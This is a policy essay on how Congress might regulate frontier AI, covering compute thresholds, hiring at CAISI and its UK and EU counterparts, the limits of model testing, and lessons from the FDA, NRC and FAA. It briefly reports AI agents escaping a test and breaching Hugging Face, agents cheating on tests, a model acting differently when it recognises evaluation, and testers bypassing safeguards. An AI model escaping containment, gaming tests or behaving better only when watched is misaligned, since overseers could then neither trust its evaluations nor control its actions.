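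The AI proposals differ in this way. Anthropic's draft would make the Commerce Department convince a judge that a model was dangerous. Under Gottheimer's bill, a developer would generally have to carry out the National Security Agency's recommendations before release, MeriTalk reports, but it could go ahead if the government missed its deadline. The drafters could understand AI well and still disagree about who should bear the burden of delay.

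If Moe is right, more expertise wouldn't prevent bad design and might even help opponents find the clause that would do the most damage. But ignorance and bargaining can also reinforce each other, because a supporter who doesn't understand why a clause matters may trade it away for very little.

These theories also have a weakness, because almost any flaw in an agency can look deliberate in hindsight, even when legislators simply made a mistake.

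### A worked example: the computing threshold

The FRONTIER Act, like California's SB 53, starts with models trained using more than 10^26 computing operations. Altman warned the Senate in 2023 that any such threshold would have to change, and might have to come down as developers found more efficient methods.

Suppose that each year better methods halve the computing needed for a given level of ability. A model that takes 10^26 operations to build today would take 1.25 × 10^25 in three years. A developer could then build an equally dangerous model, and the law wouldn't apply. Meanwhile, cheaper chips would let more companies cross the threshold, including some whose models were no longer near the frontier.

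A legislator might, out of ignorance, write a 10^26 threshold into a statute in the belief that it would always separate dangerous models from safe ones. An hour with a good adviser could correct that mistake.

But the FRONTIER Act's sponsors evidently knew that its thresholds might need to change, because they would let the under secretary raise them, though not lower them. Ignorance is a poor explanation for allowing only increases, especially when better methods would justify lower thresholds.

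It looks more like a promise to smaller companies and Republicans wary of regulation that the law would never cover more companies than Congress intended. The sponsors' public defence of the spending thresholds fits this explanation, but the negotiations weren't public.

There is also a reasonable argument for fixing the number completely. An agency that can change the definition of a frontier model can choose whom it regulates. A legislator who distrusts the agency might knowingly accept a threshold that will become outdated in order to keep the agency within its limits.

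Some other features of the 2026 bills are easier to sort by asking whether a flaw would remain if every legislator understood it.

| Feature | Would a good briefing fix it? | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| The Sanders–Casar bill compares AI with human abilities but doesn't specify average or expert | Probably | Ignorance or haste |
| The AI Kill Switch Act excludes incidents during tests | Perhaps, unless the sponsors wanted to protect testing | Unclear |
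| Gottheimer's bill allows release if the government misses its deadline | No | A deliberate choice |
| The FRONTIER Act authorises no money for most of its new office's work | No, since the gap is easy to see | Bargaining, or a plan to settle funding later |

The AI Kill Switch Act shows that technical training isn't enough. Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face breach. According to Broadband Breakfast, the bill covers only systems that companies offer to others, and it excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing". (Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a system fail or misbehave.) The breach began during a test and involved a model OpenAI had not released, so both limits would probably have excluded it.

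Lieu is one of the three members with a computer science degree. The exclusion may have been deliberate, to avoid discouraging safety tests, but two days is also very little time to work out how a breach happened.

A well-informed Congress could let the agency raise or lower the computing threshold within limits set by the statute. It could also base coverage on what models can do, as Warner's bill does. Legislators who wanted a narrow law would presumably oppose both changes even after a briefing.

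### What could help?

Congress could revive the Office of Technology Assessment without passing a new law to create it. The office still exists in statute and lacks only money and staff, as the R Street Institute's *Washington's growing AI anxiety* pointed out during Trump's first term. Zach Graves of the Foundation for American Innovation estimates that an equivalent office would now cost close to $100 million a year, according to Transformer.

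That is very little by federal standards, and Congress can fund its own advisers as generously as it likes. But Kosar says voters tend to assume Congress already has too many staff, so few politicians want to ask for more. A revived office would also need time to hire people, and might not be much use for a bill in 2027. Kornberg and Kinsella recommend expanding the GAO's team so that it can collect research and put legislators in touch with outside experts. That would probably be quicker, because the team already exists.

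Fellowships are faster still. TechCongress places technologists in members' offices, and the Horizon Fellowship places experts in Congress and federal agencies. The Foundation for American Innovation trains conservative staff, which could matter a lot for a bill that needs Republican votes. Some critics think these programmes have too many links to the technology industry. A fellow who hopes to work for an AI company later may also hesitate to propose strict rules for it.

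Lieu originally planned to begin with a commission. He thought Congress would never go straight from almost no regulation to an agency, so he wanted a nonpartisan group to recommend how to structure the agency and which AI it should cover. Congress never created the commission. Lieu has since turned towards existing regulators, and The American Bazaar's *As the pace of innovation accelerates* describes him as favouring separate rules for each sector, written by agencies such as the FDA.

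Another broad commission could easily become an excuse for delay, because Congress has already had plenty of other studies. In June 2025, Beyer called the House task force's recommendations "a great running start" and hoped Congress would take them up later that year, according to Nextgov's *House AI Task Force member optimistic Congress will move on group’s recs* (2025). House Democrats then set up their own commission to develop AI expertise during 2026, according to the Office of Rep. Zoe Lofgren's *Leader Jeffries Announces New House Democratic Commission on AI* (2025).

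A commission with a narrow job might do better. The R Street Institute criticised an earlier proposal for an advisory committee that would have had 18 months to study more than a dozen issues, with only five academics among its 19 voting members. A small technical group could spend three months studying which models a law should cover and who should be able to change that definition. Congress could negotiate the rest of the bill in the meantime.

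The newest effort is the House AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which Beyer, Moran and George Whitesides, a California Democrat, launched on November 19, 2026. *Reps. Whitesides, Moran, and Beyer Launch First Congressional Caucus* (Office of Rep. George Whitesides, 2026) presents it as the first in Congress to focus on AI safety and innovation. The older Congressional Artificial Intelligence Caucus, which Beyer and Obernolte help chair, exists mainly to inform policymakers about the technology.

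The new caucus also plans to promote legislation. After a security incident, it would bring together developers, independent experts and officials to brief members, according to *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns* (Smalley, 2026). Such a briefing might have helped Lieu and Moran in July if they had waited for one. Seven of the 26 founding members are Republicans, which is encouraging but far short of the thirty or so House Republicans Democrats would need to override a veto. A caucus also has no formal power to approve bills or compel testimony.

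A select committee on AI could hold hearings and have its own staff, and its members could spend most of their time on the subject. In October, Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become speaker in January, declined to rule one out. But Lau and colleagues cite a *Semafor* report that some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against the idea to protect their own committees' authority over AI.

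## Could the agency hire people who understand frontier AI?

Even under a good statute, the agency would need staff who can evaluate AI models. Without them, it might approve dangerous models because it relied on the developer's account, or block useful ones because it didn't understand them.

The agency would need several kinds of experts. Testers have to find out what a model can do by giving it tools, letting it work as an agent and trying many ways around its refusals. Security engineers have to keep those tests isolated and protect the models from theft. Biologists and chemists have to judge whether an answer would really help someone make a weapon. Lawyers have to turn this work into rules and orders that courts will uphold.

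The government already employs plenty of lawyers, and its national laboratories have weapons scientists. People who can test frontier models are much harder to find because AI companies want to hire them too. An agency that licensed every frontier model would need many of these testers. The office in the FRONTIER Act could manage with fewer, since private auditors would do most of the assessments, but its staff would still have to recognise a bad audit.

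### Pay and hiring times

Most federal salaries are capped a little below $200,000 a year. In 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI advertised research jobs at around $300,000 or more, and company stock can be worth far more than the salary. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, told a House hearing in July 2026 that testing experts could easily earn more in the private sector, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. He wants skilled people to join the government for "tours of duty" instead of whole careers.

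Hiring is also slow. A typical federal hire takes about 100 days, and a security clearance can add months. The FRONTIER Act allows 180 days for writing the auditor rules, and more than half of that time could pass before the first person hired through the normal process arrived. In the meantime, the office could borrow people from other departments or universities.

Federal pay rules are a bigger obstacle to hiring good testers than the total cost. Hiring 50 leading researchers at $1 million each would cost $50 million a year, half of what Representative Obernolte told the same hearing CAISI would eventually need. Congress already lets some financial regulators pay more than the ordinary federal scale, and it could do the same here. But $1 million is more than twice the president's salary, and few legislators would want to defend it. A salary of $300,000 would be easier to defend, and might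 be enough for researchers who care more about the work than the money.

Owning stock in AI companies is another obstacle to hiring. Federal ethics law generally bars officials from working on matters that affect their own finances, so a researcher with shares in OpenAI would have to sell them or stay out of much of the agency's work. Staff serving two-year tours might also be lenient with a future employer, as congressional fellows might.

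Politics can shrink the pool of candidates further. Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, became CAISI's director in April 2026. The White House removed him within days, after realising where he had worked, according to a *Washington Post* report cited in MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*. If a past job at a leading developer disqualifies a candidate, the agency will have few candidates who have worked on a frontier model.

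### Three bodies that already do some of this work

| | CAISI (US) | AI Security Institute (UK) | AI Office (EU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Created | November 2023 | 2023 | 2024 |
| Legal basis | No statute of its own | No statute of its own | A European Commission decision, with powers from the EU AI Act |
| Yearly budget | $10 million, plus about $5 million from a loan | About £66 million, with another £120 million announced in October 2026 | Part of the Commission's budget |
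| Staff | Less than a third of the British institute's | More than 100 technical staff by 2025 | More than 125 by 2025, including lawyers and policy staff |
| Access to unreleased models | Voluntary agreements with five developers | Voluntary | Voluntary so far, as far as is known |
| Powers over developers | None | None | Can demand documents, test models, order changes and impose fines |
| Published results | Some in 2024 and 2025, none since June 2026 | Regular research and test results | Guidance and a code of practice, but no known model tests |

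CAISI and the British institute show that a government can recruit good testers if it doesn't also ask them to regulate. The EU office is more like the agency Congress is debating, but it has had its enforcement powers for only four months.

### CAISI's changing job

CAISI began under President Biden as the AI Safety Institute. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give it access to major new models before and after their release, according to Brookings' *A technical AI government agency plays a vital role* (2025). Its first published test, that November, covered an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Anthropic's model. The testers got past the model's safeguards with methods already public. A report on OpenAI's o1 followed in December, 13 days after the full model's release.

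The Trump administration renamed the institute CAISI in 2025, a change that FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* described as "pivoting away from 'safety'". CAISI still tests models. In May 2026, it added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and had completed more than 40 evaluations, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often gave CAISI models with safeguards reduced or removed so that testers could see what the models could do without them.

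CAISI is a small office with a lot of work, but it has attracted some experts despite low pay. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that many people consider CAISI's technical staff among the strongest in Washington. Its head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, once led work at OpenAI on making models behave as intended.

Keeping the office stable has been harder. Chris Fall, who replaced Burns, resigned in July after three months. Arvind Raman, who runs NIST, became acting director, according to *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026). In May, the Commerce Department removed details of the new testing agreements from its website without explanation. In June, the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments, Transformer reports.

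On September 29, Trump ordered agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence" (Arnold & Porter, *What's In A Name?*, 2026). CAISI's official name then changed again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

It is also less clear who is in charge. In October, the administration planned to move three senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. A White House official attributed the move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. Cairncross lost his job in November, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Replaces Cybersecurity Official After Tech Outages*.

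Critics fear the White House will alter or suppress findings that AI companies dislike. Others think being closer to the president could bring the office more attention and money, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Both could happen, but a researcher with a good job elsewhere might hesitate to join an office that can't publish its work and has had three leaders since April.

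The administration could do all this without asking Congress because no statute sets out CAISI's duties. In June, the House Science Committee approved an Obernolte bill that would write the office into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill would provide $20 million a year. Obernolte proposed raising that to $100 million but withdrew the amendment.

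A statute would make the office harder to abolish and could require it to publish. It might also help the office recruit, even at the same salaries. A statute alone would not stop a president from appointing a loyal director.

### Why the British institute recruited well

Britain's AI Security Institute had money and political backing from the start. It grew out of a taskforce led by Ian Hogarth, a technology investor who reported directly to the prime minister. It could pay technical staff up to about £145,000, far more than most civil servants earn but much less than AI companies pay. It also had a good local pool of researchers, since Google DeepMind is based in London.

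Mint's *AI oversight* calls the British institute the best-funded body of its kind and puts its budget at about £66 million a year. ABC News makes the British budget about eight times that of CAISI, the American office, while Transformer makes it almost six times as large. The estimates differ mostly because of whether they count CAISI's loan. The funding gap is likely to widen, because the British government announced a further £120 million in October, according to AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

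Researchers at the British institute can also see their work being used. According to Transformer, OpenAI's safety report on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on Mythos and Fable each list several vulnerabilities that the institute's testers found and none from CAISI. CAISI may have found problems that the companies didn't mention. The British institute's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister, and its staff work closely with the country's cyber security agency.

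On November 30, 2026, the institute published *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, by its directors, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026). They warned that current safety techniques had "significant limitations" and that no reliable evidence showed they would be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. Burnham quoted their conclusions to a parliamentary committee the same day. CAISI's staff have no comparable way to warn the public.

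Congress could give an American regulator the same higher pay, freedom to publish and access to senior officials. But the British institute does research, and companies give it access voluntarily. Enforcement involves much more paperwork, and lawyers might keep a test result secret for months because it was evidence in a case. Companies might also talk less openly to people who could fine them.

Other researchers, though, would prefer a job in which their findings could stop a dangerous release. An agency could attract both kinds of people by keeping its testers separate from its enforcement staff and letting the testers publish. The testers would still have to share their results with the enforcement staff, so companies might remain wary of them.

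### The EU AI Office since August

The AI Office is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive. On August 2, 2026, it gained the power to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, which include frontier models. It can demand documents, run its own evaluations, order changes and issue fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide revenue, whichever is higher.

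The office used these powers quickly, sending its first formal requests for information in late August. (Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as August 24, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives August 29.) More than 30 companies that hadn't published detailed summaries of their training data had to provide them and describe how they comply with EU copyright rules. Developers of some of the most advanced models had to answer questions about security, outside evaluations and how they monitor use.

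OpenAI and Anthropic were among the recipients of the EU AI Office's requests, and the requests to them concerned the Hugging Face breach and Anthropic's three breaches, according to a Euronews report relayed in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). The office had already read the two companies' voluntary disclosures and found them insufficient. A company can refuse to disclose more to a body that relies on cooperation.

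Legal experts disagree about whether the AI Act covers these incidents. One likely reason is that its duties apply to models that companies put on the EU market, and OpenAI never planned to release the main model in the Hugging Face breach. An agency can't fix a legal gap like that by hiring experts.

The office has also appointed a lead scientific adviser and set up an anonymous channel for whistleblowers. Its public complaints tool doesn't cover the duties of general-purpose model developers, according to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026). Companies that build products on those models have a separate channel.

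On September 11, a European Commission spokesman said that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). But the Commission was still building its own secure facilities for testing models, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). It can hire outside experts, but it would be in a weak position if a company disputed their results and nobody on its own staff could repeat the test.

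Accounts up to early December describe information requests but no fines or recalls. In *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026), Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a campaign group, says she expects the first three to six months to set the tone for years. The office's work so far suggests that a regulator can start asking hard questions within weeks, but the office hasn't yet shown that it can judge the answers.

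### What tests can't show

One successful test proves that a model can do something dangerous, but even excellent testers find it much harder to show that it can't, because many failed attempts may only mean that they used the wrong method.

Suppose a model gives dangerous help in one attempt in a thousand. A tester who makes 300 attempts has about a 74% chance of never seeing that help, while a criminal who makes 5,000 has a better than 99% chance of getting it at least once. An agency could run more tests, but attackers also invent methods that testers didn't think to try.

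Something like this may have happened with Fable. According to Anthropic, CAISI found the model's original safeguards extraordinarily strong, but Amazon's researchers found a way around them. Both findings could be accurate.

This affects how Congress should write the law. If a developer had to prove that its model was safe before releasing it, no honest tester could provide the proof, and a cautious agency might block almost everything. Requiring the agency to prove that a model was dangerous would let some dangerous models through. A statute could instead base the decision on what the testers tried, how hard they tried and how much risk remained. That would be more honest, but it would leave the agency a lot of discretion.

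Models can also behave differently in tests. In 2025, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes wrote during safety tests that it thought it was being tested. A model that behaves well because it recognises a test may behave worse with real users. Testers can make scenarios more realistic and read the model's written reasoning, but that reasoning may be incomplete. Some models also try to cheat on tests, as OpenAI's agents did in July.

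Agents are especially hard to test because the final result may not show what happened along the way. In the Associated Press's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, computer scientist Sayash Kapoor gives the example of an agent that books the right flight but makes a serious mistake in the process. He says there is still no standard way to test how safely agents act in the real world. An agency that wrote a specific test into a regulation today would probably choose a poor one.

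A good test also goes out of date. If the length of the tasks a model could handle doubled every six months, an agency that took 18 months to write a rule would end up regulating models that could handle tasks eight times as long as when it started. A model can improve even after release if users connect it to better tools. A single test before release would miss those improvements, so the agency would need to test again later.

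### Would a testing body without powers be enough?

Brookings argued in March 2025 that Congress should pass a law creating a permanent body to test models but not license them. Companies in a hurry may neglect dangers to the public, and a trusted government tester could tell the companies and their customers how well a model's safeguards work. Developers would take part voluntarily. Congress would fund the body properly and let it hire well-paid, nonpartisan experts.

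The essay takes NIST's work on facial recognition as its model. Since 2017, NIST has tested software that developers submit voluntarily and ranked it by how accurately it identifies people of different ages, sexes and races. Buyers can compare products, so developers have a reason to improve them.

This plan should appeal to people who fear a powerful regulator, because a body that can't block a model can't cause many false rejections, and companies have less to gain by capturing it. The experience of CAISI and the British institute also suggests that it could find staff.

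The comparison with facial recognition is weaker than it looks, though. A company suffers when its facial recognition software is inaccurate, but it loses nothing when a stranger attacks a hospital using the same chatbot the company uses. It may therefore not care whether tests show that the chatbot can help with such attacks. The essay also dismissed fears of out-of-control AI, mainly fears of human extinction, as fantasies that distract policymakers. But 16 months later, OpenAI's agents escaped a test and broke into Hugging Face, so a testing body would now have to take loss of control seriously.

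The main objection is that testing without authority changes little. The Commerce Department's Jeffrey Kessler pointed to CAISI when Congress asked about the Fable shutdown, but according to Transformer, the office played only a minor role. Its staff seem to have tested the model days before the shutdown, and the decision came out of a struggle among presidential advisers and business leaders. No law requires federal officials or AI companies to listen to CAISI.

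The British institute also lacks legal powers but has had much more influence, which suggests that CAISI's problem is partly its poor standing with decision-makers. But British influence has limits too. In October, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told companies not to release systems whose risks they couldn't control, according to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). He had no AI law to enforce this, and the government was only beginning to consider how companies should report incidents and near misses.

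Congress could give test results more weight without giving the testers a veto. It could require CAISI to publish its findings, with any dangerous details removed, and require the commerce secretary to explain in writing any decision that went against those findings. Under these rules, Lutnick might have had to explain publicly in June why his department restricted Fable despite CAISI's reported findings.

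## What does the record of earlier regulators show?

The government bodies that test AI models are too new to show whether a regulator would do more good than harm, so people on both sides argue from older industries. Opponents of an AI agency cite delayed medicines and nuclear plants that were never built, while supporters cite the safety of air travel. Economists still disagree about the numbers behind the best-known examples.

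### Drugs

Under a 1938 law, a company had to give the FDA evidence that a new drug was safe. If the agency didn't object within a fixed period, at most 180 days, the company could sell it. (Representative Gottheimer's bill would treat AI models in much the same way.) In 1962 Congress removed the deadline and also made companies prove that a drug worked.

Congress passed a stricter drug law after thalidomide, a sedative, caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies, mostly in Europe. Seidman's *The Politics of Policy Analysis* (1977) recounts that Frances Kelsey, an FDA medical officer, had already kept the drug off the American market under the old law by insisting on better tests. So the FDA's most famous success came before the stricter law and owed a lot to one stubborn official. But the old law barely regulated experimental use. Some 1,200 American doctors had received 2.5 million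 "experimental" tablets, about 20,000 patients had taken the drug, and ten babies had been born with deformities.

The economist Sam Peltzman argued in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973) that the 1962 law did patients far more harm than good. He counted an average of 41.5 drugs with new active ingredients a year from 1951 to 1962, and 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970. He used prescription sales, spending on doctors and the number of existing drugs to predict that companies would have introduced about 41 a year without the law, and he blamed the law for the whole shortfall.

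Peltzman's evidence suggested that most of the missing drugs would not have been useless. He reasoned that doctors would stop prescribing a useless drug once they had some experience of it, but sales of the drugs introduced before 1962 mostly held up. He put the lost benefit at $300–400 million a year, plus about $50 million because established drugs faced less competition. Patients also wasted less money on drugs that didn't work, but he thought this saved at most $150 million and probably less than half that. The net effect was like a 5 to 10% tax on every drug Americans bought.

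The weakest part of the estimate is its assumption that the law caused the whole shortfall. *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation* (Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas, 1978) lists several other possible causes. Companies may have used up the easier discoveries in the 1950s, thalidomide may have made doctors and manufacturers more cautious, and better science may have led companies to run more safety tests even without the law.

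To separate these causes, they compared the United States with Britain, which didn't tighten its rules as much until 1971. Between 1960–61 and 1966–70, the number of new drugs discovered per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States and about threefold in Britain. If the American figure would have fallen as much as Britain's anyway, the American law roughly doubled the cost of discovering a new drug, which is a large effect but much smaller than the full sixfold change. Their fuller calculation gives a factor of 2.3.

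Critics also disliked Peltzman's use of sales to measure a drug's worth, and Senator Gaylord Nelson pointed out at Senate hearings in 1973 that doctors often prescribe drugs they shouldn't. The paper also left out safety, the main reason many people wanted the law. In a longer study, Peltzman concluded that Americans would probably be better off accepting a higher risk of another thalidomide for faster access to major new drugs. An FDA witness replied that he didn't know what dollar value to put on a child born without arms or legs.

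Nelson kept asking Peltzman to name one important drug that Britain had and the United States lacked. Peltzman mentioned two heart drugs, practolol and oxprenolol, as examples of drugs the United States had wrongly kept out. A few years later, Britain took practolol out of general use because it had damaged patients' eyes, blinding some of them.

Some of the delay had little to do with the statute. According to Seidman, the FDA approved no new cardiovascular drugs between 1968 and 1972, partly because one suspicious official had the power to block them. The agency then removed the bottleneck without a change in the law. An AI regulator with a small technical staff could easily develop the same problem.

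In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge drug companies fees to pay for faster reviews. The median review time fell from 26.6 months before the fees to 9.9 months after another reform in 2012, according to *Analysis of US Food and Drug Administration new drug and biologic approvals* (Seoane-Vazquez, Rodriguez-Monguio and Powers, 2024). Average annual approvals rose from 23 to 45. Advances in cancer research and biotechnology explain some of that rise, and the FDA also accepted weaker evidence for some drugs.

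Whether faster reviews saved lives overall depends heavily on one drug. In *Assessing the Safety and Efficacy of the FDA*, Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2005) estimated that earlier access saved the equivalent of 180,000 to 310,000 years of life, while drugs that companies later withdrew for safety reasons caused the loss of at most 56,000. But the researchers relied on side effects reported to the FDA, and most side effects go unreported.

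The FDA approved the painkiller Vioxx in 1999. A 2005 study in *The Lancet*, whose lead author worked at the FDA, estimated that the drug had caused between 88,000 and 140,000 serious heart attacks in the United States before its maker withdrew it. If 44% were fatal and each victim lost 16 years of life, the lower figure implies more than 600,000 lost years, enough to cancel all the gains from faster reviews. The FDA might have approved Vioxx after a slower review too, so it would be unfair to blame the fees for all of this harm. Another FDA official dismissed the deaths as the product of a mathematical model. Still, this one mistaken approval may have outweighed the benefits of years of faster reviews.

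Speed can also be very valuable. *Peltzman Revisited*, a more recent study of the costs of FDA regulation, finds that the accelerated approval of Covid vaccines in 2020 had unprecedented net benefits.

How strict the FDA should be seems to depend on the disease. It normally expects a trial in which a useless drug would have no more than a 2.5% chance of passing. *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?* (Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat, 2019) calculated the threshold that would do the least total harm for each disease, counting harm from both approving useless drugs with side effects and rejecting good ones. The best threshold was between 23.9% and 27.8% for pancreatic cancer, which kills most patients quickly, and between 1.2% and 1.5% for prostate cancer, which is usually less deadly.

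The FDA was therefore far too strict for one disease and somewhat too lenient for another. *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* (Montazerhodjat and Lo, 2015), an earlier version of the study, gives a threshold of 16.6% for cirrhosis of the liver and traces the standard thresholds to quality control in manufacturing. These results depend on the model's estimates of how often new drugs work and how bad their side effects are. But they make it hard to defend a general complaint that the FDA is too slow or too careless.

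### Nuclear power

From 1954 the Atomic Energy Commission was responsible for both promoting nuclear power and making sure it was safe. In the mid-1960s it worked on a new estimate of how many people the worst possible reactor accident could kill. The estimate ran as high as 45,000, and the commission didn't release the results until 1973. Some of its experts also doubted that the emergency cooling systems would work, and complained that their superiors didn't want to hear these doubts.

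In 1974 Congress abolished the commission and split its work. Safety regulation went to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), and research and promotion went to a separate agency that later became part of the Energy Department. The FRONTIER Act would partly recombine the two roles by relying on the Commerce Department, which also promotes exports of American AI.

Critics blame the NRC for the collapse of nuclear construction, pointing out that no reactor whose developer first applied to the NRC began operating until 2023, almost half a century after the agency opened. This excludes the dozens of plants that began under the agency's predecessor and received their operating licences from the NRC.

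The timing also weakens the critics' case, because the NRC was too new to have caused most of the fall in reactor orders. Utilities ordered about 40 reactors in 1973 and four in 1975, the agency's first year. The 1973 oil shock had slowed the growth in electricity demand, interest rates were high, and many utilities no longer needed the plants they had already ordered.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) may well have made the nuclear industry's later problems worse. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, it required changes to plants that were already under construction. The resulting delays were expensive because utilities had borrowed heavily. At 10% interest, a $2 billion debt grows to $3.2 billion in five years. A Long Island utility spent more than $5 billion on the Shoreham plant, which never operated commercially, largely because local officials refused to take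 part in evacuation planning.

Engineering studies suggest that regulation explains only part of the rise in nuclear construction costs. *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction Call for a New Approach to Engineering Design* (Eash-Gates et al., 2020) attributed more than half of the increase between 1976 and 1987 to "soft" factors such as the supervision of workers. Safety rules could have caused some of those costs, so the study doesn't settle how much regulation is to blame. The two newest reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia received their NRC licences in 2012 and took more than a decade to finish, at a total cost of over $30 billion. An unfinished design, poor workmanship and the bankruptcy of the main contractor explain much of the delay and expense.

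The NRC probably made a bad market for nuclear plants worse, but utilities would have cancelled many plants anyway. If the NRC caused even a modest share of the cancellations, the harm could be serious, because utilities burned coal instead. The climate scientists Pushker Kharecha and James Hansen estimated in 2013 that nuclear power had prevented about 1.8 million deaths from air pollution worldwide since 1971. However, the United States has never had an accident on the scale of Chernobyl, and nobody knows how much of that is due to regulation.

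Congress and the president have recently pushed the NRC to move faster, a correction that took Congress half a century to make. The ADVANCE Act of July 2024 told the NRC to regulate without unnecessarily limiting the use of nuclear energy, and an executive order in May 2025 called for decisions on new reactors within 18 months. NRC staff finished their safety review of a TerraPower reactor in Wyoming in about that time, well ahead of the original schedule. It is too early to know whether the faster reviews are missing safety problems.

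### Aviation

Air travel is the favourite example of people who want a regulator. According to Boeing, jet airliners in the United States and Canada had about 40 fatal accidents per million departures in 1959, fewer than two a decade later, and about 0.1 in recent years. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025), a position paper, links the improvement to increasingly strict rules and cites the 1958 law that created what is now the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA).

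The FAA deserves some of the credit for safer air travel, but a comparison with the 1959 crash rate exaggerates how much. So few jets were flying that year that a handful of crashes produced a very high crash rate. Engines, radar and weather forecasts also improved, and airlines had their own reasons to avoid crashes, since passengers can see them on the news.

A particular rule is easier to judge. In the early 1970s, pilots regularly flew working airliners into mountains or the ground because they didn't know how low they were. Don Bateman, an engineer at a private company, had developed a device that warned them, and some airlines bought it voluntarily. After a crash near Washington in 1974, the FAA required it on all large airliners, which brought it to airlines that would have waited. Such crashes became much rarer.

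Aviation also relies on people reporting mistakes before they cause an accident. In 1975 the FAA set up a confidential reporting system, but pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could punish them. The system moved the next year to NASA, which had no power over pilots, and it has since received well over a million reports. An AI agency might need a similar arrangement if it wanted companies to report near misses.

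The FAA doesn't have enough engineers to check every part of a new airliner, so it authorises some of the manufacturer's employees to approve parts of the design. When Boeing developed the 737 MAX, the FAA at first delegated about a third of the certification plans to the company. By late 2016 Boeing was handling 79 of the 91 plans, according to the Transportation Department's inspector general.

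A new system on Boeing's 737 MAX could push the plane's nose down because of a single faulty sensor. Boeing made the system much more powerful during development, and important FAA specialists didn't know. Two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. After the first crash, an FAA analysis estimated that without a fix, the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The agency let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on new software.

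The FRONTIER Act's auditors would be more independent than Boeing's engineers, but the developer would still choose them, pay them, and know much more about the model. Delegation failed because the FAA had handed over so much of the work that its own staff no longer understood one of the most dangerous parts of the plane, not simply because Boeing was dishonest or the FAA lazy.

A regulator can also have the right data and do nothing with it. In January 2025 an army helicopter and a regional jet collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people and ending almost 16 years without a major American airline crash. Investigators found records of 85 very close encounters between helicopters and planes at the airport in just over three years, a pattern the FAA could have noticed.

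### Homeland Security

People who fear a hurried AI law often have something like the Department of Homeland Security in mind. Congress created it in November 2002, 14 months after the September 11 attacks, by combining all or part of 22 agencies into a department of roughly 170,000 employees. The GAO put the merger on its list of high-risk programmes within months. The department didn't get a clean financial audit until 2013. In 2015, news leaked that undercover investigators had got weapons or fake explosives past its airport screeners in 67 out of 70 tests.

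Congress made the Department of Homeland Security's work harder by refusing to reorganise its own committees. In 2004 the 9/11 Commission found that the department's leaders had to answer to 88 committees and subcommittees. The incoming committee leaders who oppose a select committee on AI are likewise protecting their jurisdiction.

Merging old agencies is very different from hiring a few hundred AI experts, though, and one small programme inside the department is a much closer comparison. In 2006 Congress told the department to regulate security at chemical plants that terrorists might attack, and gave it six months to write the rules. It more or less met the deadline, but then struggled to judge the security plans companies sent in and didn't approve the first ones until 2012. The GAO calculated in 2013 that clearing the backlog could take another seven to nine years.

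The FRONTIER Act's new office would have about as long to write its rules for auditors as the chemical programme had to write its own. The programme's record suggests that writing rules on time is easier than enforcing them, and that an office without enough trained inspectors can go years without doing so. The programme improved and cleared its backlog faster than the GAO expected. But its authority was temporary, as an AI agency's would be if Congress had to keep renewing it, and Congress let that authority lapse in July 2023 after one senator blocked a quick extension.

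### When the government held back

Apple couldn't sell the first iPhone until the Federal Communications Commission had approved its radio equipment. Carmakers need a federal certificate on emissions before they can sell a new model, and the federal government has set safety standards for the design of cars since the late 1960s. An opinion piece in the Idaho State Journal, written against Representative Khanna's call for an AI agency like the FDA, is therefore partly wrong to argue that cars and smartphones improved because nobody needed a regulator's permission to build them.

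But the piece is right that no official had to decide whether a phone should have a camera. A regulator that decides only narrow questions can leave companies a great deal of freedom, much more than they would have under an agency that had to decide whether a general-purpose AI model was good for society.

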